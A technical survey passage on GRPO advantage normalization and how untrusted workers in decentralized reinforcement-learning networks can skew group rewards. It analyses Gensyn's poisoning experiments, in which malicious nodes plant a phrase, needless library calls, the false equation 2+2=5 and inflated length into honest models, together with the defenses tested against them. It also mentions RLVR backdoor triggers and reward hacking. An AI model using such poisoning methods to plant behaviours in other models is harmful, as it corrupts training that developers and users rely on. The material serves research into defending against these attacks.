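Those shifts are very large compared with the spread inside a single group, where scores typically have a standard deviation of only 0.165. Four overall standard deviations equal 28 of the group's own. With that figure, the variance formula gives 14.5%, the same as the measurement. It also predicts that a shift of one overall standard deviation would remove about half the contrast. Li and colleagues recalculated advantages from saved scores and did not train a model on the altered ones, so the test measures the loss of information,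 not the harm to a model. They propose an estimator called RoVR to limit the influence of the extreme score.

A fixed reward range limits the damage by an amount that depends on the spread of the other rewards. Suppose a judge scores eight responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives them 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. A worker then replaces one of the 0.65 responses with one that scores 0.

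| Response | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 0.50 | −1.60 | −0.29 |
| Reward 0.60 | −0.53 | +0.13 |
| Reward 0.80 | +1.60 | +0.99 |
| Replaced response (0.65, then 0) | 0 | −2.43 |

The gap in normalized advantage between the best and worst unchanged responses falls from 3.2 to 1.3. The advantage of the response with reward 0.60 also changes from negative to positive, because the mean reward drops from 0.65 to 0.57. A worker with one of the group's eight slots can cause both changes with a single bad submission.

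The fixed range limits the loss of contrast less when the other rewards are close together. If the group has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.02, the same replacement leaves 9% of the contrast, compared with 68% at a standard deviation of 0.2. The contrast never falls to zero, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a population standard deviation above 0.5. Two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 therefore have advantages at least 0.2 apart.

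Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the differences among the unchanged responses. The extreme response's advantage would then be limited only by the range of the rewards.

### Sign errors from checkers and judges

An advantage can also have the wrong sign when no worker interferes, because scorers make mistakes. In Xin's comparison of four rule-based math checkers, switching checkers reversed the sign of only 0.01% to 0.18% of advantages, depending on which two were compared. The strictest checker requires an exact text match, while the most lenient accepts equivalent fractions, percentages and reordered sets. The checkers give pass/fail rewards, so an advantage can turn from positive to negative only if the verdict on that response changes.

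The count leaves out groups that switch between unanimous and mixed. The strictest checker made 67.0% of groups unanimous and the most lenient made 64.8% unanimous, so at least 2.2% of groups had no advantages under the strictest checker but some under the most lenient.

It also compares checkers with one another instead of with the truth. On 5,556 hand-labeled responses, the exact match agreed with the labels 75.9% of the time, and a looser text match agreed 89.5% of the time. Xin deliberately included cases in that sample where the checkers disagreed, so both methods probably do better on ordinary responses.

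Judge models can be much less consistent. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three of them score travel plans for two to eight people on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers built 60 plans and made 55 variants of each, changing the order, formatting or phrasing but keeping every fact.

For medium and good plans with eight travelers, the variants' scores had a variance of 1.10 (a standard deviation of about one point), compared with 0.42 when the judges scored identical text repeatedly. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, but its score for one plan rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when the plan discussed the same travelers in a different order.

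To estimate how often such errors reverse a sign, Zheng and colleagues model each score as the true reward plus an independent Gaussian error with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. Mean-centering subtracts the average error as well, which leaves an error variance of $\sigma_\xi^2(1 - 1/G)$. Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of the true rewards in the group divided by $\sigma_\xi^2$. A response whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the group mean then gets the correct sign with probability

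$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For groups of eight, the probability is 0.78 at an SNR of 0.5, 0.86 at 1 and 0.98 at 4. If a judge's errors are as large as the real differences between responses, about one in seven of these advantages has the wrong sign. A response only half a standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign three times in ten.

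Zheng and colleagues calculated these probabilities rather than measuring them in training. They built the 60 plans to three different standards of quality, so the differences between them can't be used to estimate how much eight samples from one model would differ. The measured errors suggest that the SNR could be low. With an error of one point, the true quality of the eight plans would need a standard deviation of two points for the SNR to reach 4.

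A worker that can run the judge itself can also exploit the judge's sensitivity to wording by scoring several versions of the same response and submitting the one with the highest score.

Ono and colleagues calculate how easily an error in a reward model could flip a particular sign. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a vector of features $h_j$, computed from the response, by a vector of weights $w$. The mean-centered reward is then $w \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average feature vector of the group. The smallest change in $w$ that can reverse its sign has length

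$$\frac{|w \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

The group mean appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized advantage, so the sign of a response's advantage can be easy to reverse in one group but not in another. The sign is easy to reverse when the response has unusual features for its group but a reward close to the mean.

Ono and colleagues assume that flipped signs are a common cause of reward hacking, in which the measured reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. They tested this by giving less weight to responses with fragile signs. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, their method won more comparisons than rival methods in most settings, as judged by a separate reward model that stood in for human preferences. This result fits the assumption but does not prove it, because the method also shrinks most advantages,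 and smaller updates alone could slow reward hacking.

### Rewards that depend on the group

In all of these cases, each response's reward is independent of the other responses, and the group only changes what the trainer compares that reward with. Some training methods use rewards that depend on the rest of the group. For example, a diversity bonus rewards a response for differing from the others, to stop the model from converging on one answer. A worker can then change both a response's reward and the group mean.

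Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyze several such rewards. One has the form $q(1 + \lambda D)$, where $q$ is the quality of the response, $D$ its average distance from the others, and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. Take $\lambda = 2$, let $D$ be the share of the other responses that give a different answer, and consider a problem with two correct answers, A and B. Every response in these groups of four is correct, with $q = 1$:

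- One A and three Bs. The A differs from all the others and has a reward of 3. Each B differs from one of its three neighbors and has a reward of 1.67. The mean is 2, so the mean-centered reward of the A is +1.
- Three As and one B. Each A now has a reward of 1.67 and a mean-centered reward of −0.33.

With a pass/fail reward, all responses within each group would get the same reward. The bonus makes the rewards graded, so a correct answer can get a negative advantage. The worker can cause this with copies of the same answer and doesn't need a better response. In a horizontal network, a worker could do it without seeing the other workers' responses if it can guess which answer most of them will give.

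Rewards based on comparisons within the group depend even more on its make-up. If a judge compares every pair of responses and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, the rewards add up to the same total in every group of the same size, so eight poor responses get as much total reward as eight good ones.

Mean-centering also weakens a diversity bonus when the model samples its own groups. A response that differs from its neighbors earns a bonus, but it also raises theirs. The gradient of the group's average reward counts both effects with a weight of 1. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which includes the neighbors' rewards, and Gao and colleagues prove that this gives the effect on the neighbors a weight of $-1/(G-1)$. For a bonus that adds up differences between pairs of responses, the two effects are equal, so the bonus keeps this fraction of its proper weight:

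$$\frac{1 - \frac{1}{G-1}}{1 + 1} \;=\; \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

The fraction is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. The proof assumes that the model sampled the responses independently, so the fractions may not hold for a group that a worker filled.

In a group of two, the bonus is lost completely no matter who wrote the responses, because both get the same bonus and subtracting the mean cancels it. With the multiplicative reward above and $\lambda = 2$, two different answers of quality 0.8 each get a reward of 2.4, and two identical ones each get 0.8. The advantages are zero in both cases.

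Gao and colleagues tested the theory by training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. The reward included a penalty for agreeing with the other responses in the group. Before training, the squared distance between the model's answers and the human proportions was 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, and the model settled on the majority answer, as the theory predicted.

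Groups of four and eight ended at a distance of 0.18, slightly better than the untrained model. Giving each response credit for the change it made in the group's average reward reduced the distance to between 0.07 and 0.08 at all three group sizes. The GRPO runs used mean-centering only. Also dividing by the standard deviation did not help, and gave distances of 0.51 for groups of two and 0.21 for groups of four.

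On open-ended prompts with the multiplicative reward, the number of distinct answers in ten attempts fell from 4.33 for the untrained model to 2.65 after GRPO training with groups of two. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the trained model answered 23 seven times out of ten. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the distance bonus, from 1 to 2 made the responses in the training groups more alike. In a pair, the mean-centered reward of the first response is $\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d)$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quality scores and $d$ is the distance between the responses, so a larger bonus only magnifies the difference in quality.

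## Gensyn's poisoning experiments on decentralized GRPO

If a response passes the checker, GRPO reinforces everything in it, including text that has nothing to do with the answer. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev and colleagues tested how far a hostile worker can exploit this. The paper came out in November 2025 and then in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics venue. Two of the three authors work at Gensyn, which builds tools for machine learning on computers with different owners. Gensyn once ran a decentralized reinforcement learning network, RL Swarm, which is now in the archive section of its documentation and has no official swarms running.

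### The setup and the planted behaviors

In the experiments, each node trains its own copy of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every iteration the nodes exchange 12 responses to each of 32 prompts. Malicious nodes supply a quarter of these responses, which is three per group in a horizontal network or eight whole groups in a vertical one. The experiments used five random seeds.

The math runs use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A response gets a reward of 1 if the right answer appears between its answer tags and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. The coding runs ask for a short Python program that prints the answer to a math question, and the reward function checks only the program's output.

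The attackers tried to plant four behaviors:

- Text: the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning, in a horizontal network.
- Code: needless calls to a small arithmetic library, which stands in for a malicious one, in a horizontal network.
- Math: the false equation 2 + 2 = 5 inside a solution that still ends in the right answer. This attack works only in a vertical network, because the attacker has to pick prompts where the sum comes up.
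- Length: correct responses that run on much longer than they need to, in a vertical network. The authors call this a denial-of-service attack.

In the first three attacks, the attackers crafted responses by editing correct solutions. In the length attack, they only selected from responses the model itself had written. The measure of success was the share of the honest nodes' responses that contained the planted content, or response length for the length attack.

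### What the honest models learned

The attacks reached success rates of up to 100%, in as few as 50 iterations. The text attack was especially fast. Blagoev and colleagues report in a summary on Gensyn's blog that, with a quarter of the nodes malicious, nearly all of the honest nodes' responses contained the attacker's phrase within 20 iterations. Before about iteration 15, honest models often wrote versions of the phrase that were a word or two off. The researchers also planted a nonsense phrase at the start of every sentence and concluded that an attacker can insert almost any text this way.

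The math attack did more damage than its success rate reflects. The rate counts only responses that make 2 + 2 equal 5, but some honest models learned other wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 3. The honest models' accuracy dropped sharply on held-out questions that involve 2 + 2.

The code attack was less successful. Honest models often solved the problem without any of the library's four functions, and sometimes they called an exponentiation function that the library doesn't have. The authors counted both as failures for the attacker. The honest models' rewards also fell significantly during the code attack and slightly during the text attack. The authors note that both attacks ran in horizontal networks, but they have no strong evidence that this caused the drops.

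In these runs the attackers had the reference answers. To test whether withholding the answers would protect a network, the researchers had attackers treat the most common answer among several of their own attempts as correct. The text and length attacks worked about as well as before. When a model is improving at a task, its most common answer is usually right, so hiding the answers offers little protection on problems the model can mostly solve.

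With 3-billion-parameter models, the success rate still passed 50% within 20 iterations, but most attacks took longer to succeed, and the code attack did no better than on the smaller models.

The group-standard-deviation identity suggests why a planted phrase might last longer than a planted error. Once an honest model opens nearly every response with the phrase, the phrase is about as common in its correct responses as in its wrong ones, so the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel and the groups the model samples itself do almost nothing to remove it. A false equation, however, often leads to a wrong final answer, so it appears more often in wrong responses and gets a negative push.

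### How much of a group the attacker needs

In an appendix, the authors calculate how the influence of poisoned responses depends on their share of the group, assuming that every poisoned response has a reward of 1 and every other response a reward of 0. They multiply the advantage of a poisoned response by the poisoned share $f = c/G$, where $c$ is the number of poisoned responses, and plot the product for groups of 12, 16, 24 and 32. Under these assumptions, the product is the total push, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$.

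Group size doesn't appear in the formula, so the four curves have practically the same shape. They peak when the attackers' share is one half and are fairly flat around that point. At one fifth, the push is 0.40, or 80% of the maximum. At one quarter, the share in the main experiments, it is 0.43, or 87%. An attacker with three of the 12 slots therefore loses little compared with one who has six, as long as all the honest responses fail.

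That condition often holds early in training, when the models mostly write gibberish and haven't yet learned the answer format, but it holds less well later. The authors model this change by drawing the honest rewards in a group of 12 from a Gaussian distribution and raising its mean. As the honest responses improve, the poisoned ones have less influence, and the attacker needs a larger share of the group to compensate. The authors still consider the effect strong at low shares of poisoned responses when the honest rewards average 0.4.

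With pass/fail rewards, the same decline takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a horizontal group has three poisoned responses that pass and nine honest ones:

| Honest responses that pass, out of nine | Advantage of each poisoned response | Sum of the poisoned responses' advantages, divided by 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
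| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The poisoned responses are the same in every row. They lose two thirds of their influence when six of the nine honest responses pass, and all of it when all nine pass, because every response in the group then gets the same reward. The paper gives the same explanation for the slower attacks on the 3B models, which are better at the task, so the poisoned responses get smaller advantages.

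A vertical attacker doesn't face this decline because no honest responses enter the group. The authors expect the attack to work best when half the group's responses are poisoned and the other half are wrong, which keeps the push at its maximum no matter how good the honest models become.

### Low participation in vertical and horizontal networks

Gensyn's researchers also reduced the share of malicious responses to see when the attacks stop working. The horizontal text attack stopped succeeding at very low participation, while the success of the vertical math attack hardly declined. They conclude that vertical networks are easier to attack with few malicious nodes, as they expected, because the attacker controls every response to its prompts.

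The arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. Suppose attackers supply a share $f$ of all responses. In a vertical network they fill a share $f$ of the groups, with a total push of at most 0.5 in each, so the average over the batch is at most $f/2$. In a horizontal network, if a share $m$ of the responses in each group passes, the poisoned ones contribute

$$f\,\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}$$

in every group. This is more than $f/2$ whenever $m$ is below 0.8. With a quarter of the responses poisoned and a third of the honest ones passing, the horizontal attackers' average is 0.25 and the vertical attackers' is at most 0.125. By this measure, the vertical attackers come out ahead only when the honest models pass nearly three quarters of the time.

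The two tests also planted different behaviors, so they don't isolate the effect of the network's structure. The phrase has to replace the ordinary opening of every response, while the false equation only has to change what the model writes after "2 + 2 =". Honest nodes also rarely work on prompts where that sum comes up, so they seldom counteract the change. These differences could explain why the math attack needs so few responses, even if control of the whole group also helps. Running the same attack in both kinds of network at each level of participation would separate the two explanations.

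### The length attack uses only the model's own answers

Of the four attacks, the length attack comes closest to testing group composition alone. Every response is correct and was written by the model itself, and an honest worker could have submitted any of them. The attacker changes only which samples reach the group, yet the honest models' responses still became longer.

The checker doesn't reward length, so the model can only learn to write longer responses through the comparison within groups. If long responses make up a larger share of the correct responses than of the wrong ones, the update favors whatever long responses have in common. An honest worker's group can have the same imbalance by chance, but it varies from group to group, while an attacker can create it in the same direction every time.

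The attack was much more effective on the 3B models, although most of the other attacks were less effective on better models. The authors suggest that larger models may be able to write longer chains of reasoning. A better model also produces more correct responses, which gives the attacker more to choose from. The effect levels off, though. The main runs allowed 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together, and raising the limit to 1,280 or 1,536 didn't lengthen the responses much.

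### What the defenses stopped and what they missed

Gensyn tested whether GRPO's optional drift penalty would hold back the planted behavior in the horizontal text attack. At weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty gave minimal protection and slowed ordinary learning.

They also argue against discarding responses with outlying rewards. Early in training, the few successful responses are the outliers, and the model needs them to learn. In a group of 12 with one correct response, that response has an advantage of 3.32, so a filter on extreme values would remove the most useful sample first. The filter would also miss a vertical attacker's evenly split group, where every advantage is 1 or −1. They also point out that older defenses against poisoning in distributed training, which compare the numerical updates that participants send, don't carry over directly to a network whose nodes exchange text.

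The authors built two defenses of their own. The first is a token-likelihood check for networks where every node has the same model. A node runs each incoming response through its own copy and checks that every token is among the 50 most likely at its position, which is the range the sampler draws from. The second is a judge, a separate language model that reads each response and decides whether it is correct, relevant and free of malicious content. If the judge rejects a response, its reward becomes 0:

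$$r_i = r_i^{\text{checker}} \times r_i^{\text{judge}}$$

| Planted behavior | Token-likelihood check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Code | Stopped it | Stopped it, according to the paper |
| Math | Did not stop it | Attack worked until about iteration 50, then the models unlearned the error |
| Length | No effect | No effect |

The token-likelihood check fails against the math attack because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even for a model that would normally write "4". According to the blog summary, it caught roughly 20% of such responses. The check fails against the length attack because the model did write those responses. The authors suggest that nodes could also share their sampling seeds and make the computation reproducible bit for bit, so that others can regenerate each response. Gensyn has since released a tool for reproducible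 inference. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a live network that checks tokens against shared public randomness but can't stop a worker from withholding an entire group.

The paper and the blog summary disagree about whether the judge works on code. The paper reports that the judge stopped the attack completely, while the blog summary says the researchers did not manage to use the judge on coding tasks because code is hard to assess. The judge's success on code is therefore less certain than its success on the planted phrase.

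By the sign proof for pass/fail rewards, a response that the judge rejects can't get a positive advantage. If the unpoisoned half of a vertical group fails and the judge rejects every poisoned response, the whole group scores 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

How well this works depends on the judge's mistakes. Gensyn gave several versions of the judge 100 poisoned responses of each kind, four times each, along with good solutions from GSM8K. All but one version reasoned step by step before deciding.

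| Judge model | Poisoned math accepted | Poisoned text accepted | Good solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 14B (used in the experiments) | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B, deciding without reasoning | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14B judge is the only one that catches nearly all of the planted text, but it also rejects about a quarter of the good solutions. The larger 32B judge accepts almost every good solution but misses more than a third of the planted phrases, often because it doesn't mention that they are irrelevant.

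The 14B judge's rejections of good solutions also distort the advantages in GRPO. In a group of 12 correct responses, a judge with this error rate would reject three on average. Each of the three would get an advantage of −1.73 instead of 0, and the other nine would get 0.58. If the judge tends to reject a particular style, such as terse solutions, the model will learn to avoid that style. The error rate comes from the dataset's own solutions, so it may differ for responses the model writes in training.

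Gensyn also tried using each node's own model as the judge, which would avoid running a second model. The models ended up accepting everything. They earned no reward for a good verdict, and early in training most of their verdicts were not a readable yes or no.

None of the four attacks tries to evade a defense. An attacker could add text meant to persuade the judge to accept a response, which the paper describes as the obvious next threat and leaves to future work. The results in the table above therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the judge or don't respond to it, though a worker in an open network could probably find out which defenses the network uses.

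### Whether normalization is to blame

The paper traces the attacks to GRPO assigning the same advantage to every token of a response. It favors rewards for individual tokens or steps, which could penalize only the planted part. But it calls an ideal version impractical because that would need a model that already does the task well enough to judge each token.

Every run divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, although the runs differ in the planted behavior, the share of malicious responses, the size of the model, the arrangement of the network, the drift penalty and the length limit. The experiments show that attacks succeed under GRPO's usual formula, but they can't show how much the division contributes or whether the same attacks would fail without it.

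The arithmetic suggests that an attack can work without the division, since mean-centering alone gives a passing poisoned response a positive advantage in any mixed group. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) also reports a way to poison training with automatically checked rewards without filling groups, by adding a small amount of poisoned data to the training set to plant hidden triggers.

Another experiment from the same lab shows that group composition can cause harm without an attacker. In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B and a 3B model together on GSM8K, using groups of 12 and dividing advantages by the standard deviation as usual. The 3B model ended up noticeably worse when both models contributed to the same groups than when each group came from one model. The researchers had predicted this, since a shared group scores each response against the average of both models.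 Their method discards some responses that are unlikely under the model being trained, but only those with a negative advantage, and the discarded responses still count toward the group's mean and standard deviation. A poisoned response that passes the checker would have a positive advantage, so this filter would keep it. They didn't test the method against attackers.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation affects how much an attacker gains from poisoning a small share of the group. For large groups, Bay and Yearick show that the update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and to $p(1-p)$ without it, where $p$ is the success rate. If one fifth of a group is poisoned and all the other completions fail, the update is 80% of its maximum with the division and 64% without it. Both expressions peak at a success rate of one half, so an attacker who controls the whole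 group could still reach the maximum in either case.

Measuring the effect in practice would require repeating the attacks with rewards that are mean-centered but not divided by the group's standard deviation. Removing the division also shrinks every update, so the learning rate would need adjusting until both versions learn equally fast without attackers.

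## Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (March 2025) proposed GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and called it Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They wanted to remove a bias from ordinary training and did not test the method against hostile workers, so its effect on a worker's influence has to be worked out from the arithmetic.

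### The difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues object that dividing by each group's own standard deviation gives questions different weights. If the model almost always or almost never solves a question, the rewards in its group barely vary, so the division enlarges those advantages the most. They call this the question-level difficulty bias. Reinforcement learning methods often normalize advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales every question equally.

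By the group-standard-deviation identity, GRPO's update from a pass/fail group is $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $\sigma$, so its update is $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. Both methods give the most weight to an evenly split group. In groups of eight, an even split gets 1.5 times the weight of a group with one correct response under GRPO, and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO. GRPO is therefore biased toward lopsided groups only relative to Dr. GRPO, since it still gives them less weight than balanced ones.

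Dr. GRPO also changes how the objective treats length. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and the model learns to write long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. Every token then counts equally, so a long correct response has more influence than a short one. That could help a worker who submits long responses on purpose, as in Gensyn's length attack, but nobody has tested that attack against Dr. GRPO.

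Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO prevented this and reached similar accuracy. Since Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length as well as the division by the standard deviation, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation. The derivations below leave out the length division.

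### The arcsine objective

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the quantity that training maximizes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a prompt. Because $\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, summing over all correct responses gives

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, p$$

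The average score vector of a correct response is therefore $\nabla p / p$. The probabilities of the wrong responses add up to $1-p$, so their average score vector is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. In a large group that the model samples itself, $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ approach these averages, and the contrast approaches

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ approaches $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the contrast by $\sigma^2$ or by $\sigma$ gives the two updates:

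$$\text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad \nabla p \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The last step uses the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derived the arcsine objective as a special case of a general rule. If a method's update is $\omega(p)$ times the contrast between correct and wrong responses, the method maximizes a function of $p$ whose slope is $\omega(p)/(p(1-p))$. Statisticians use the arcsine transformation for a different purpose, to make the noise in a measured proportion roughly independent of its true value.

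Both objectives increase with $p$, so both are highest when the model solves every prompt. Dr. GRPO gives an increase in $p$ the same weight on every prompt, but GRPO weights it by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2.0 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1% or 99%.

### How much weight moves to extreme prompts

In July 2026, Bay and Yearick measured the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. The dataset includes how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Problems with success rates between 40% and 60% would account for 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

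These shares assume very large groups. With eight responses, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time produces a unanimous group about two times in three, and neither method learns from those groups. GRPO's average update on this prompt is only 54% of the large-group value, compared with 93% for a prompt solved half the time, so the weights of 4.6 and 2.0 fall to about 2.5 and 1.9. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, extreme prompts received 14.3% of the gradient under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO, a much smaller difference than with very large groups.

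The same simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable number that set its success rate, and took the starting success rates from Big-Math. After 150 training steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate of the hardest quarter to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO had raised it to 0.88. Bay and Yearick explain that updates on hard prompts shrink in proportion to $\sigma$ under GRPO but $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO.

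Unlike prompts given to a language model, the simulated prompts share no parameters, so learning to solve one can't help or hurt another. Dr. GRPO's updates are also at most half as large as GRPO's at the same learning rate, so part of the gap may come from Dr. GRPO training more slowly overall.

### The case for keeping the division

Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation adjusts the step size in this way. For a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, so longer steps are safe on prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The division lengthens the steps for those prompts.

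Their bound on how fast training converges is lower with the division than without it once the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps falls below 0.4. In their runs it was below that level almost from the start. The proof assumes that each prompt has a single correct response, that the trainer knows the exact gradients, and that prompts don't interfere with one another. The researchers don't expect its constants to carry over to real training, so they also ran experiments, with groups of eight and three random seeds:

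| Final accuracy (%) | Divided by group standard deviation | Divided by batch standard deviation | Mean-centered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, easier GSM8K problems | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5B model, harder GSM8K problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5B model, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

The 1.5B runs used the learning rate that worked best for mean-centering alone, so the learning rate did not favor dividing by the standard deviation. Division still gained a lead of two to four points in the middle of training, when prompts had come to differ in difficulty.

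The lead disappeared with the 7B model, which could solve 68% of the training prompts before training. In most of its groups, every answer got the same reward, and the remaining prompts were similar, so the division did little reweighting. In a single run on harder problems, the same model ended about six points ahead with the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported consistent improvements from normalization in its NeurIPS 2025 abstract, but the 2026 version limits the claim to training sets whose prompts vary in difficulty.

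Ge and colleagues also propose a method that keeps the division but draws prompts in proportion to their recent standard deviations. On average the sampling cancels the division, so the update again follows the gradient of the plain success rate. With the 7B model, the method reached 87.1%, one point ahead of mean-centering. In a network with untrusted workers, though, a worker could affect which prompts the trainer draws, because the standard deviations come from the groups that workers submit.

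### Where the division distorts learning

The curvature argument covers pass/fail rewards for questions with fixed answers. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) added a small graded bonus to a rare success reward while training language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Success earned a reward of 10. The bonus, which the model earned for predicting what it would observe next, could change the reward for a whole episode by at most 0.1.

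Training collapsed in every ALFWorld run that kept both this bonus and the division. The models learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but stopped completing tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus accounts for most of the remaining differences in reward, and the division enlarges them to the usual scale of normalized advantages. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, and final success rates were 1% or lower at all three sizes tested. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus.

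A worker could create the same situation by filling a group with failures. In the earlier example, where the grading program gives 0.2 for formatting, a well-formatted wrong answer among seven complete failures had the same advantage as a lone correct answer. Without the division, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.175 and the correct answer 0.875. Gao and colleagues point out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

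The division can also change what training converges to. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event, with the log of the probability given to the actual outcome as the reward. The best strategy under this reward is to report the true probability. Models trained with GRPO instead learned to give the highest available probability to events with a true probability above one half, and the lowest to the others.

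A short calculation shows why. Suppose the predictions in a group cluster around $m$ with a small spread $\delta$. If the event happens, a prediction $q$ has a mean-centered reward of about $(q-m)/m$, and the standard deviation is about $\delta/m$. If it doesn't happen, these are about $-(q-m)/(1-m)$ and $\delta/(1-m)$. Dividing cancels $m$ in both cases. If the event's true probability is $p$, the average advantage is then

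$$\frac{(2p-1)(q-m)}{\delta}$$

Predictions above the cluster therefore get a positive advantage whenever $p$ exceeds one half, even if $m$ is already too high. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, its average calibration error (the gap between predicted and observed frequencies) was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was about the same.

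### What changes for a worker who fills the group

Under Dr. GRPO, a correct response in a group of eight gets an advantage of $1 - k/8$. The three test groups compare as follows:

| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response, GRPO | Advantage of a correct response, Dr. GRPO | Total push, GRPO | Total push, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 | 0.33 (66% of maximum) | 0.109 (44% of maximum) |
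| 4 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.50 (100%) | 0.250 (100%) |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.33 (66%) | 0.109 (44%) |

Only the ratios within a column matter for the comparison, because a higher learning rate can make up for uniformly smaller advantages. Ge and colleagues note that the AdamW optimizer cancels most of a constant scale factor.

Under Dr. GRPO, a worker who chooses the other seven responses can still change a correct response's advantage by a factor of seven, but the largest increase over an even split is smaller and the largest decrease is bigger. Seven wrong responses multiply the advantage by 1.75 compared with an even split, down from 2.65 under GRPO. Six correct responses and one wrong one divide it by 4, up from 2.65. In a group of 64, the largest possible multiplier over an even split falls from almost 8 to just under 2.

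Under Dr. GRPO, the total push of a lopsided group falls further below the maximum than under GRPO, which hurts a worker who can get only one response past the checker. A worker who can choose $k$ freely will avoid this loss by submitting an even split. That worker gains more over honest sampling than under GRPO, because honest groups on hard prompts contribute less to training under Dr. GRPO. If the model solves a problem one time in four, an even split has 1.5 times the average total push of an honest group under Dr. GRPO, compared with 1.3 times under GRPO. If it solves the problem one time in twenty, the ratio is 6 under Dr. GRPO and 4.3 under GRPO.

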